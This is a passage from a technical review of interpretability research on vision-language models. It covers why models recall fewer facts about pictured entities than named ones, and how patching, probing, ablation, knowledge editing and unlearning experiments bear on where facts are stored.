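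They then calculated the directions from the class names, using either the unembedding matrix or the backbone's states for the written words. Neither set of directions worked better than random ones. However, the autoencoders they trained on text and images together suggested that text and image representations, though mostly separate, had more in common in deeper layers.

Differences between layers may explain part of this. Rajaram and colleagues found that replacing all visual tokens with zeros in an early layer made the descriptions incoherent, but doing so after layer 12 barely affected their coherence. They concluded that information from the picture reaches the text positions in the early to middle layers. Representations at the image positions may therefore become more like text after most of the information the model needs from them has already been transferred. Coherence is an imperfect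 measure, though, since a fluent description can still be wrong.

This timing agrees with the result for GPT-J, in which most of the neurons that contributed from image positions were in layers 5 to 10. It also helps reconcile that result with the neurons Pan and colleagues found in higher layers, because those neurons act at the text position, after the information has arrived there.

Text-derived changes did work for sound when Lin and colleagues changed only the neurons they had selected using both recordings and descriptions. Rajaram and colleagues changed the whole vector at each image position, including parts that may be unrelated to the concept. LLaVA-NeXT could therefore have a small set of shared neurons even though adding a whole text vector fails to steer how it interprets an image.

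## How a pictured thing is matched to facts the language model knows

Some questions about a picture depend on a fact the picture doesn't show. Suppose someone gives a model a photograph of the Perito Moreno glacier and asks which country it is in. The model has to identify this particular glacier and then recall that it is in Argentina, a fact the language backbone probably learned from text that named the glacier.

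*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a common failure with the example of a glacier in Argentina. A vision-language model can recognise the glacier and still give the wrong country, even though its original text-only backbone answers correctly when the question contains the glacier's name.

### From a name to a fact

When a question names the glacier, language models seem to find the answer in two stages. Feed-forward blocks in the early to middle layers add information about the glacier at the token positions of its name. Attention at the end of the prompt then picks out what the question asks for, here the country. This account comes from experiments by Meng, Geva and others on text-only models, summarised in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026).

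The order of the layers can make such a fact unreachable from a photograph. Suppose a neuron in layer 4 has a key that matches "Perito Moreno glacier" and a value that favours "Argentina". When the name is written in the prompt, the state matches the key by layer 4 and the neuron activates. If the visual tokens only come to resemble the name in layer 18, layer 4 has already run and won't run again at those positions. The model could then retrieve the country from the photograph only if a later layer also stored the fact.

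Text-only models have a similar problem with questions such as "Who is the mother of the inventor of transistors?" Biran and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a model may use so many layers to identify the inventor that too few remain to look up the mother.

### How much recall drops

In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) measured how much less accurately the same model answers factual questions about a subject when given its picture instead of its name. They collected 15,395 pictures of well-known people, landmarks, paintings and logos, and kept only those whose subject a model could name. When the picture replaced the name, accuracy fell from 45.3 to 27.6 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 65.6 to 53.4 percent for LLaVA-1.6-34B and from 47.6 to 43.3 percent for Qwen2-VL.

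The models often answered questions about a pictured person's spouse or parent with the name of the pictured person. One would expect this mistake if the name became available too late for the models to look up facts about that person.

Venhoff and colleagues instead compared 14 vision-language models with the language models behind them. They used GPT-4.1 to help write 15,000 questions about pictures from Wikipedia, and tested each model until it had answered 1,000 questions about things it had identified correctly. When shown pictures, 11 of the 14 recalled fewer facts than their language models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for nine of the models. In the "with reasoning" columns, the models were told to write a few sentences of reasoning before answering.

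| Model | Type | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | adapter | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | adapter | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-12B | adapter | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | adapter | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | adapter | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | adapter | 49 | 53 | 52 | 56 |
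| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | cross-attention | 36 | 31 | 42 | 40 |
| Gemma-3-12B | native | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | native | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

Native models were trained on images and text together from the start. They have no text-only original, so the "name" columns seem to show the same model answering a written question. Each model answered questions about the things it had recognised, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

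With 1,000 questions, a gap of two or three points could easily be chance, so the finding is much firmer for the LLaVA and Pixtral models than for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost two points, or Gemini 2.0 Flash, which lost three. For the adapter models, training on images could also have erased facts from the backbone, which would lower the score even if the model could recall all the remaining facts from pictures. But Cohen and colleagues found a large gap for LLaVA-1.5-7B using the same weights throughout, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

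Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, used a stricter filter on seven models, including GPT-4V. They kept a question only if the model could identify the object and answered correctly when given both the picture and the name, and they dropped questions the model could answer from a meaningless image. On the remaining questions, the models averaged 84.7 percent accuracy with the name and 42.1 percent with only the picture. The filter guarantees a fairly high score with the name, so the gap looks larger than it would on unselected questions. But a model that could access its knowledge equally well from either input should have scored about as high with the picture.

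One of the tests used arithmetic rather than facts about the world. The models had to add or multiply, with one number given either as a digit in the text or as a picture of a handwritten digit. Accuracy was 98.7 percent with text and 31.3 percent with pictures, even though the models had identified the digits. The difficulty therefore extends beyond looking up stored facts to other steps that use what a model has recognised.

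More recent models still make this kind of error, but another kind is more common. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, on two sets of questions. In 13 to 21 percent of cases, the model passed a recognition test and failed the original question, but answered correctly once the question named the pictured thing. In another 37 to 64 percent, it passed the recognition test but failed even when given the name.

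The recognition test only required the model to answer yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones. A model could pass it even if it couldn't produce the name "Perito Moreno" unaided, so some of the apparent recall errors may be recognition errors. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026), a study of models that reason before they answer, attributes most of their errors to misrecognition. When given the entity's name, the models answered most of these questions correctly.

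### Tracing the answer through the question's words

Basu and colleagues tried to find the layers that supply the fact, using 9,700 factual questions about images. Applied to the glacier, their version of activation patching works as follows:

1. In the clean run, LLaVA receives the photograph and the question "In which country is this glacier?" The researchers record the probability of "Argentina".
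2. In the corrupted run, they keep the photograph but replace "this glacier" with, for example, "the Taj Mahal". The question no longer depends on the picture, and the probability of "Argentina" falls.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but copy in the output of one feed-forward or attention block from the clean run, at one position. Sometimes they copy several neighbouring layers at once.

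The effect of restoring layer $\ell$ at position $t$ is

$$E_{t,\ell} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Argentina}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Argentina})$$

In LLaVA, the feed-forward blocks in layers 1 to 4 had the largest effect, and restoring a single layer was often enough. The researchers also tested the text-only backbone with questions that named the entity. There, the important feed-forward blocks were in layers 4 to 7, and the researchers had to restore at least five layers together to see a clear effect. They concluded that vision-language models retrieve facts from earlier layers than language models do.

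Measurements of attention's contribution at each stage showed that, in the first layer, the words referring to the picture, here "this glacier", drew mainly on roughly the last 36 of LLaVA's 576 visual tokens. Attention in layers 16 and 17 then carried information from these words to the end of the question.

Basu and colleagues suggest that the last visual tokens may summarise the image. But these tokens come from the bottom row and a half of patches, which in a photograph of the glacier might show only water. They are also the visual tokens closest to the question, which may partly explain why they receive so much attention.

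### Editing an early layer

Basu and colleagues then tested whether they could correct answers by editing an early layer. Their method, MultEdit, changes the output matrix $W$ of one feed-forward block. It records the matrix's input $x$ at the last word of "this glacier", and searches for an output $z^*$ that would make the model answer "Argentina". It then chooses the new matrix $W^*$ that minimises

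$$\lVert W^* x - z^*\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W^* - W\rVert^2$$

The first term makes the block produce the desired output, and the second keeps the new matrix close to the old one. The solution can be written as

$$W^* = W + \frac{(z^* - Wx)\,x^{\top}}{\lambda + x\cdot x}$$

The edit has no effect on inputs at right angles to $x$, and a large effect on inputs that resemble it.

Editing LLaVA with MultEdit raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.07 to 0.82 on about 450 questions that the model had answered incorrectly. The probability was 0.76 with reworded questions, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell by about 1.5 percentage points. For facts about rare landmarks, the probability after the edit was 0.83, or 0.79 with reworded questions, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.4 points. MultEdit did better on all these measures than two ways of fine-tuning the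 model.

Editing layer 2 worked best, but edits to middle and late layers also had some success. Whether a successful edit proves that the layer stored the fact is a separate question.

These measures don't show what the edit attached "Argentina" to. The input $x$ comes from the position of "this glacier". If $x$ contains little information about the photograph at layer 2, it will be similar for every glacier, and the edited model might then place an Icelandic glacier in Argentina too. The unrelated questions came from general collections about everyday pictures and film directors, so they would rarely reveal this error. A better test would be to ask the same question about other glaciers, and about Perito Moreno both in a different photograph and by name.

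### Tracing the answer through the picture

Venhoff and colleagues disturbed the picture instead of the question. They added random noise to the visual tokens in the vision-language model, and to the name in the text-only backbone. For each block, they then estimated how much its change in output contributed to the change in the answer:

$$a_{\ell}(t)=\Big|\sum_d G_{\ell}(t,d)\,\big(H^{\text{clean}}_{\ell}(t,d)-H^{\text{noisy}}_{\ell}(t,d)\big)\Big|$$

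$H_{\ell}(t,d)$ is coordinate $d$ of the block's output at position $t$, and $G_{\ell}(t,d)$ measures how strongly a small change in that coordinate affects the answer. The results are averages over 100 correctly answered questions per model.

In all the text-only backbones, both the early layers at the positions of the name and the middle to late layers at the end of the prompt mattered. In three LLaVA-style models, only the layers at the end of the prompt mattered. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both sets of layers, whether they received the picture or the name.

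The LLaVA models had answered these 100 questions correctly, so they can evidently retrieve some facts without the early layers. The backbone must hold those facts in later layers as well, or in a form that later layers can use. This suggests that it doesn't store every fact just once, in one early layer.

Venhoff and colleagues tested whether the LLaVA models failed because they lacked the early layers' contribution. For each model, they took 100 questions that the backbone answered correctly from the name but LLaVA answered incorrectly from the picture. They recorded the output of the backbone's early feed-forward blocks at the name (for example, "Perito Moreno Glacier") and inserted it into LLaVA's early layers. LLaVA's input doesn't contain the name, so they used gradients to choose the position where the insertion should help most. On average, this corrected 35 percent of the answers,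 compared with 16 percent when they chose the position at random.

The later parts of LLaVA can therefore still use this information when they receive it. But the inserted vectors came from the original backbone and probably already contained something about Argentina, so the test doesn't show that LLaVA's own early layers still store the fact. The researchers also chose the position by how much it favoured the backbone's answer, which gave this method an advantage over random placement.

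A third method, back-patching, used only LLaVA's own states. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the researchers copied the visual tokens' states from layers 6 to 16 into layers 1 to 11, so that the early layers could process them again in a more developed form. Across the three models, back-patching corrected only 13 percent of the answers. Either the copied states didn't yet represent the entity clearly, or they represented it in a form that the early layers couldn't use.

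### Why the early layers seem both important and unused

Basu and colleagues found that the early layers matter most in LLaVA, while Venhoff and colleagues found that LLaVA fails to use them. The two studies traced different things. Basu and colleagues replaced "this glacier" with "the Taj Mahal" in the question, which left the photograph intact but made the model ignore it. Restoring an early layer at those words may only make the model treat the question as being about the picture again, which the layer could do without containing anything about Argentina.

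This would also explain the difference between layers 1 to 4 and layers 4 to 7. In the text-only backbone, the replaced words were the entity's name, so the layers that mattered had to supply something about that entity. In LLaVA, the replaced words were a phrase such as "this building", which could refer to thousands of things.

Basu and colleagues also added noise to both the visual tokens and the words that refer to the picture. They then could not recover the answer by restoring layers, even ten at a time. They concluded that noise in so many tokens does too much damage for the method to work. The result also fits Venhoff and colleagues' finding that LLaVA's early layers do little with the identity of a pictured thing.

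Swapping photographs avoids the problem with noise. In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) did this with a LLaVA-1.5-7B they had fine-tuned on profiles of people. They kept the question "Where does this person live?" and changed the face. The feed-forward blocks that restored the answer were in layers 7 to 12, at the visual tokens. When the question contained a name and they changed the name instead, the blocks were in layers 0 to 5, at the name. So in this model, a face leads to a fact several layers later than a name does.

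### Late recognition or late transfer

Venhoff and colleagues think LLaVA recognises pictured things too late. To test this, they gave each model a photograph with a factual question about it, and trained a probe at each layer to predict which of 50 ImageNet classes the photograph showed. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply from the middle layers onward. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they did well at every layer.

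However, the probes used the average state at the positions of the question's words, so they measured when information about the picture had reached those positions. They could not detect information that was still only in the visual tokens. Those tokens must have contained the class in some form from the start, because CLIP's output already separates the ImageNet classes well.

Cohen and colleagues ran a model on two pictures and, at one layer, replaced the visual tokens of one picture with those of the other. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, replacing a glacier's tokens with a basketball player's at any layer up to about 14 should make the model name the player. In their tests with different types of subject, the model named the inserted subject every time. The result changed abruptly for replacements around layer 20, where the model began to name the original subject. So the text positions get the identity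 mainly in the middle layers, although they could draw on the visual tokens from the first layer onward.

In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues kept the visual tokens fixed after a chosen layer until layer 20. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed many layers of processing before it could name most subjects. LLaVA-MORE, a related model built on Llama 3.1, needed fewer. Even when the adapter's output stayed unchanged up to layer 20, LLaVA-MORE still named almost half of the subjects with a SigLIP encoder and more than 30 percent with CLIP.

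If late recognition caused the loss of facts, the loss should be much smaller for subjects that LLaVA-MORE can identify from early visual tokens. With CLIP, accuracy on these subjects fell from 44.2 percent when they were named to 26.0 percent when they were pictured. For subjects that needed more processing, it fell from 34.7 to 19.2 percent. The early group lost slightly more in percentage points, but slightly less as a share of its original accuracy (41 percent compared with 45 percent). The results with SigLIP were similar.

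Early recognition therefore seems to help very little, at least in this model. The visual tokens may contain the identity, but it may reach the question too late. The identity may also be in a form that later text positions can use to produce a name, but that doesn't match the keys of the early neurons that store facts. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, slow processing of the visual tokens probably adds to the delay.

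The timing of the answer supports the same conclusion. Ashok and colleagues applied the logit lens to LLaVA at the last position of multiple-choice questions. The probability of the model's chosen answer usually began to rise earlier when it answered correctly from the picture than when it answered incorrectly. In the correct cases, much of the rise came in layers 15 to 25. A probe on layer 20 predicted failures with 92.6 to 99.3 percent accuracy on the four collections of questions used to build the test. It was only 64.3 percent accurate on a different collection of everyday questions, so the probe had probably learned some patterns specific to the first four.

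### Writing the name first

If the model writes "This is the Perito Moreno glacier" before it answers, the name becomes part of its input, and the early layers can process it as they would a name in a written question. In Venhoff and colleagues' tests, asking for such reasoning raised Pixtral-Large's accuracy from 56 to 71 percent, close to the 72 percent its backbone reached with the same kind of prompt. LLaVA-1.5-13B recovered about half of its loss. LLaVA-1.5-7B did slightly worse than before, which the researchers attribute to less orderly answers.

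Reasoning must also help in other ways, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points when its original gap was only two, and it finished eight points above its backbone. The two prompts weren't identical, since the one for pictures asked the model to describe the image and identify the entity as well as recall background knowledge.

Putting an image into words also helps when the image contains text. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) reports that one model answered 66.4 percent of questions correctly from its own transcripts of images, but only 55.7 percent from the images themselves. The gap ranged from about 7 to 14 percentage points across the models tested. The transcripts were accurate, so the models must have recognised words that they failed to use when answering from the images.

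Models don't always need a name to make a match, though. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), models had to match parts of one picture to parts of another. They did better when the parts had familiar names, and teaching them made-up names for unfamiliar things also helped. Training them directly on the matching task worked too, without making them rely on names.

### What training on more images changes

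LLaVA-1.5 learned to connect pictures with language from about 1.2 million examples, while Qwen2.5-VL's multimodal training used more than 4 trillion tokens. Both models join a separate encoder to a language model through an adapter, but Venhoff and colleagues think the larger training explains why Qwen2.5-VL loses so little when it has to recall facts from pictures. GPT-4o is natively multimodal but still scored four points lower with pictures. Model size alone doesn't remove the gap either, since Pixtral-Large lost 12 points.

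More training on images could help by changing the visual tokens so that they match the keys that names already activate, by passing the identity of the pictured thing to the question's words earlier, or by teaching later layers some of the facts. Venhoff and colleagues found early activity at the visual tokens of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which supports the first possibility. But the models also differ in their encoders, backbones and data, so no one has yet isolated the effect of the amount of image training.

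Ko and colleagues' fine-tuned LLaVA shows that training on images can store facts so that the model can recall them from a picture. To locate the change, the researchers copied parts of the fine-tuned backbone into the original model, which didn't know the people in the profiles. Copying only the feed-forward weights produced 79 percent of the effect of copying both the feed-forward and attention weights, and copying only the attention weights produced 58 percent, so the two contributions overlap. The largest gains came from layers 8 to 15, close to the layers that mattered when the researchers swapped faces.

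This is direct evidence that the backbone's weights store the new facts. It doesn't show that facts learned from text alone, such as the location of a glacier, are stored in the same layers.

Models with little or no loss of recall may still process pictures more slowly than names. Paraselli and colleagues gave seven models a false statement, similar to one placing Perito Moreno in Japan, and then asked about the entity by name or with a picture. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B kept to the fact learned in training in 2 percent of cases with the name and 83 percent with the picture. When asked for the artist of a painting or sculpture, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so in 4 percent of cases with the name and 52 percent with the picture. The difference was small or absent for some other facts, such as birth years, and for most questions with the larger Gemma-3-27B.

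Paraselli and colleagues attribute this to timing. When the question contains a name, early attention can connect the name with the false statement and suppress the feed-forward blocks that would otherwise supply the learned fact. With a picture, the connection forms too late to suppress those blocks. Switching off feed-forward blocks at the visual tokens made the models follow the false statement more often, and so did copying the visual tokens' later states into the first layer, which brought the results close to those for names.

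A written name in the question also exactly matches the name in the false statement, which a photograph can't do. When the false statement contained a picture instead of the name, the models followed the statement more often if the question used the same picture, but the effect was weaker with a different picture of the same entity. Exact matches therefore seem to matter as well as speed. Asking the models to reason first didn't reliably remove the difference between names and pictures.

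New facts that a model learns through one kind of input don't automatically become available through the other either. Fu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *MMKU-Bench*, trained InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on new or changed facts and found that the models could use what they learned from text with pictures only to a limited extent. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) reports partial transfer in the opposite direction. The researchers taught three models new facts only by training them to generate images, then asked about the facts in text. Training the models to connect pictures and answers for some of the entities also improved their answers about the others.

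Ashok and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a remedy for models like LLaVA that needs less computation. They would train the adapter on factual questions as well as captions, so that it learns to produce visual tokens that trigger recall of facts stored in the backbone. The adapter processes each patch separately, so this could work only if the encoder had already gathered enough information about the glacier into individual patches. Cohen and colleagues' results with fixed visual tokens don't show whether it had, because the text positions could still combine information from many patches before the model named the subject.

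## What each kind of test can prove about storage

Correcting a model's answer by editing a layer doesn't prove that the layer stores the fact. MultEdit could correct some of LLaVA's answers by changing an early, middle or late layer, and if each success proved storage, LLaVA would have to store the same fact throughout its backbone. The other tests can also succeed for reasons unrelated to storage, so the strength of their evidence depends on how well their controls rule out those reasons.

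### Probes

A probe shows that a concept is present in a part's activations. The usual false positive is a probe that has learned to recognise the concept by itself. Researchers can check for this with a control task, in which the labels are arbitrary. Suppose they have several photographs of each of 200 animals, half of them horses. In the real task, the probe predicts whether the animal is a horse. In the control task, the researchers toss a coin for each animal and label all its photographs A or B. They train the probe on some of the photographs and test it on others of the same animals. The probe can only pass by memorising which animal has which label. Its selectivity is

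$$S = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

If the probe scores 95 percent on horses and 90 percent on labels assigned by coin toss, it can learn almost any grouping, so its success with horses is weak evidence of how the encoder arranges animals. The same 95 percent would be much more informative if the coin-toss score were 55 percent.

Even a selective probe might work because horses are easy to tell apart in the raw pixels. To check for this, researchers can train the same probe on a copy of the encoder with random weights. Both copies receive the same photographs, so a higher score on the trained copy must come from its weights. This comparison is as close as probes get to evidence of storage. The difference can be small, as it was in the text experiments by Ye and colleagues. Even a large difference wouldn't show which of the earlier layers was responsible,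 or that the model uses the information.

### Ablation

If switching off some neurons changes an answer, the model was using them. The usual false positive comes from general damage to the model. For example, adding noise to the "bear" neurons made MiniGPT-4 write a row of Rs. The standard control is to switch off the same number of random neurons in the same layers, preferably repeating this with many random sets to see how much the effect varies.

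Comparing the selected neurons with an equal number of random ones may not be enough. Researchers usually select neurons that respond strongly to the input, while a random set contains many that hardly respond. Switching off the selected set therefore changes the residual stream more, whatever those neurons represent. A stricter control matches the size of this change or uses neurons that the same method selected for a different concept. If switching off the neurons selected for bicycles stops the model from naming bears, the method has probably found neurons required for naming things in general.

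An ablation that has no effect doesn't prove that the neurons were irrelevant, because other parts of the model may compensate for their loss, which is called self-repair. A large effect doesn't prove storage either, since the neurons may only pass on a distinction that an earlier part made.

### Patching

Patching shows that the copied activations contain something that affects the answer. A layer's full state includes everything that earlier layers wrote, so it can contain a fact that the layer itself doesn't store. Copying only one block's output, as Basu and colleagues did, excludes what earlier layers wrote, but that output may still depend on information from those layers.

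Basu and colleagues also tested questions with a second condition, stated in the text, such as the year in "Name a movie directed by this director in 2006". For these questions, middle layers mattered as well as early ones, and they concluded that the model needs more of its stored knowledge to satisfy two conditions. However, they had also corrupted more of the question, so patching had more to restore.

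Results for single layers can also depend on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes a tool for locating and editing facts in language models. When a prompt placed the Eiffel Tower "in the middle of" Paris, patching pointed to layer 16. With "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", it pointed to layer 12, and with a third wording, layer 20. Rewording a prompt about the Space Needle moved the result from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a few examples, but the weights were the same each time, so the result can't simply be the layer where the fact is stored. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with several wordings. They should also replace the subject with another of the same kind, as Ko and colleagues did with faces, so that patching doesn't merely restore the instruction to look at the picture.

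### Editing where the fact seems to be

Researchers often edit the layer that patching identifies and treat a successful edit as confirmation that the information is stored there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether patching and editing results agree. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain.

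For each fact, they added noise to the subject's name and then restored the output of five neighbouring feed-forward blocks from a clean run. This form of patching is called causal tracing. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

$$T = \frac{p_{\text{restored}}(\text{Spain}) - p_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Spain})}{p_{\text{clean}}(\text{Spain}) - p_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Spain})}$$

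They then used ROME, a method that changes one feed-forward matrix, to make GPT-J answer "Sweden". They measured success as a share of the largest possible improvement:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{edited}}(\text{Sweden}) - p_{\text{original}}(\text{Sweden})}{1 - p_{\text{original}}(\text{Sweden})}$$

If editing works best where the model stores a fact, editing success $R$ should be high where the tracing effect $T$ is high. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between them was slightly negative, at -0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

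ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other measures of success, another model and another collection of facts. They also tried four editing methods on five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing results and editing success were most closely related when they trained GPT-J to give the correct answer despite noise in the subject's name, a task that closely resembles tracing.

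Hase and colleagues' explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough addition from one layer can override what the others added. They don't dismiss tracing, which indicates where information about a fact is during processing, while an edit indicates where one can change the answer.

A more recent study, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), found that tracing effects and editing success sometimes agree. It tested two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the two measures ranked the layers in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits also worked well in many layers where tracing found little. These figures seem to compare averages over many facts, which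 is an easier test than predicting the best layer for each fact. In both models, switching off feed-forward blocks gave nearly the same results as tracing, so tracing does seem to find layers involved in recall.

### Edits in random places

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that edits can work even in randomly chosen places. They started from an earlier experiment that made Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights, more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. The earlier researchers had used probes to choose the heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones.

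In a size-matched control, the researchers repeated the experiment with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The probe-selected heads worked much better, which at first supported the choice. But the edits were simple averages of the same activations that the probes had used to select the heads, so heads with poor probes also received poor edits.

Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set. If $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer and $H$ is the selected set, the edit adds

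$$\Delta = (a\cdot o)\sum_{h\in H} W_h b_h$$

to the residual stream. Training chooses $a$, which sets the edit's strength for each input, and the vectors $b_h$. The matrices $W_h$ already belong to the model. With these edits, random sets often worked as well as the selected heads, and nearly as well as fine-tuning in all layers. Even single heads could be enough. Of 24 random heads that the researchers tested one at a time, five worked as well as fine-tuning in all layers, and none of the five had a high probe score.

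Truthfulness is a broad tendency, so it may be easier than a single visual concept to change from many places. The experiment still shows why edits at random control locations need the same optimisation as edits at the preferred location. If a trained edit also works elsewhere, its success is not evidence that the preferred location stored the concept.

### From edited text to answers about pictures

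An edit to a model's weights could provide better evidence about storage if researchers made it using written questions and tested it with photographs. If the model uses the same weights to answer both kinds of question, an edit that changes its answer to a written question about a fact should also change its answer when the question is about a photograph.

*MC-MKE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) selected facts that two models already got right from both text and pictures. It changed each fact using a written question and a plain black placeholder image, then asked about a photograph without naming the subject. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used text alone and edited only the neurons that contributed most to the answer. The table gives the share of questions that received the new answer.

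| Study | Model | Edit | Text questions | Questions with a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | InstructBLIP | MEND | 66% | 56% |
| Zhang and colleagues | InstructBLIP | fine-tuning the last backbone layer | 99% | 90% |
| Fu and colleagues | InstructBLIP | text neurons | 89% | 61% |
| Fu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | text neurons | 66% | 26% |

Fine-tuning seems to carry over best, but afterwards the model answered only 4 percent of unrelated questions correctly. A model that gives the new answer to almost every question will also give it to the one about the photograph. MEND, which uses a second network to calculate a more targeted weight change, left 79 percent of unrelated answers correct, so its 56 percent carry-over rate is better evidence of shared storage, at least in InstructBLIP. In the other model, MiniGPT-v2, MEND changed only 3 percent of the answers even in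 text.

Fu and colleagues conclude that models store the same knowledge in separate pathways for text and images. The overlap between the top 50 neurons for text-only questions and the top 50 for questions with images was only 0.018 in InstructBLIP and about 0.3 in Qwen-VL. But their editing results suggest that the separation is not complete. When they edited InstructBLIP's image neurons first, the model gave the new answer to 84 percent of the questions with images and 87 percent of the text-only questions.

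The low overlap may also be partly due to the presence of a picture. When InstructBLIP received both the picture and the entity's name, its top neurons were almost the same as with the picture alone (an overlap of 0.93). A useful control would be to find the text neurons while showing the model an irrelevant picture. The black image in the study by Zhang and colleagues served this purpose, which may be one reason their MEND edits carried over fairly well.

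The layer an edit changes may also matter. *DualEdit* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that text and visual representations are most sensitive to editing at different layers. An edit that works for text questions might therefore fail for picture questions because it changes the wrong layer for pictures, even if both kinds of question eventually use the same fact.

### When a shared fact still doesn't transfer

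In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) had more control over what the model knew. They invented 100 people, each with a name, a three-digit favourite number, generated portraits and written descriptions. They used text alone to teach Gemma-3-4B the number that went with each name. They also taught it to name the people, either from portraits or from descriptions.

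The version that learned names from portraits gave the right number for 65 percent of new portraits, although no portrait had come with a number in training. The version that learned names from descriptions was right for only 5 percent. So a model can recall a fact it learned from text when shown a picture, if it also learns which name belongs to each face. This is good evidence that text and pictures can share a stored fact.

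The same experiment shows why failed transfer is poor evidence of separate storage. The version trained on descriptions named the person from a new description every time and gave the right number for 99 percent of the names. But when it had to give the number directly from a description, it was right only 11 percent of the time. No picture was involved, so the difficulty was in combining two facts.

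Text edits carry over even less well to the images a model generates. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited facts in models that generate both text and images, for instance changing the color of apples to blue. The best edits changed about 92 percent of the text answers for one type of fact, but overall, at most 18.5 percent of generated images reflected the change. Asking the model to write out the relevant fact first raised the share of correct images by up to 18.6 percentage points. The edited knowledge could therefore influence the images, but its effect was often too weak without this extra step. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* reports a similar gap in the other direction, where models could draw many facts that they had learned from training images but could not state in text.

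Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether teaching a model to name a pictured thing also gives it access to related facts. They edited models to name things such as the nadaswaram, an Indian wind instrument, and then asked where people play it at weddings. The edits fixed most naming errors, but the models answered only 8 to 28 percent of these factual questions about the pictures correctly. The low scores don't show that the models had stored the remaining facts but couldn't retrieve them, because the same models had answered only about 32 to 43 percent correctly across the whole collection when given the name in text.

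The study also compared editing the adapter with editing the last layer of the backbone. Both edits taught the models to name the pictures used for the edit almost perfectly. With other pictures of the same thing, the adapter edit worked only 23 to 25 percent of the time, compared with 62 to 70 percent for the backbone edit. This doesn't prove that the name is stored in the backbone, because each edit used a single picture, and the adapter can learn names that apply to new photographs when it has many examples, as it did on ImageNet. The adapter edit did 2 to 5 points better than the backbone edit on the factual questions, perhaps because it acts before the layers that retrieve facts.

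### Removing knowledge

An edit can stop a model from giving an answer without removing the knowledge behind it. *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an edit meant to make a model forget information about the subject of a picture. When the model received the right picture, the measure of leaked information fell by 42.9 points from 50.3 percent. It fell by only 3.6 points from 22.5 percent with the wrong picture, and by 2.3 points from 15.5 percent with a blank one. The edit seems to have stopped the model from using the picture to reach the information, while leaving much of the other information in place.

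A proper test therefore has to check the *same* fact by another route. In an example from *MMUnlearner* (2025), a model no longer recognised a pictured woman as an architect after unlearning, but it still gave her correct year of birth when asked in text. This shows that the model kept some knowledge of her, but finding out whether it still knew her profession would require asking about that in text too.

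Wen and colleagues compared the routes more directly by retraining their models with the wrong names. When a model had learned names from portraits, retraining it this way on descriptions mostly damaged its ability to name people from descriptions and left its accuracy on portraits largely intact. So the two routes to a name can use at least partly different weights, even if they share the facts attached to that name.

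Researchers also need to check that the model knew the fact before the removal. Otherwise, a model that never learned a woman's profession would seem to have forgotten it completely. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) requires a model to pass this check before any removal result counts.

### Freezing and swapping

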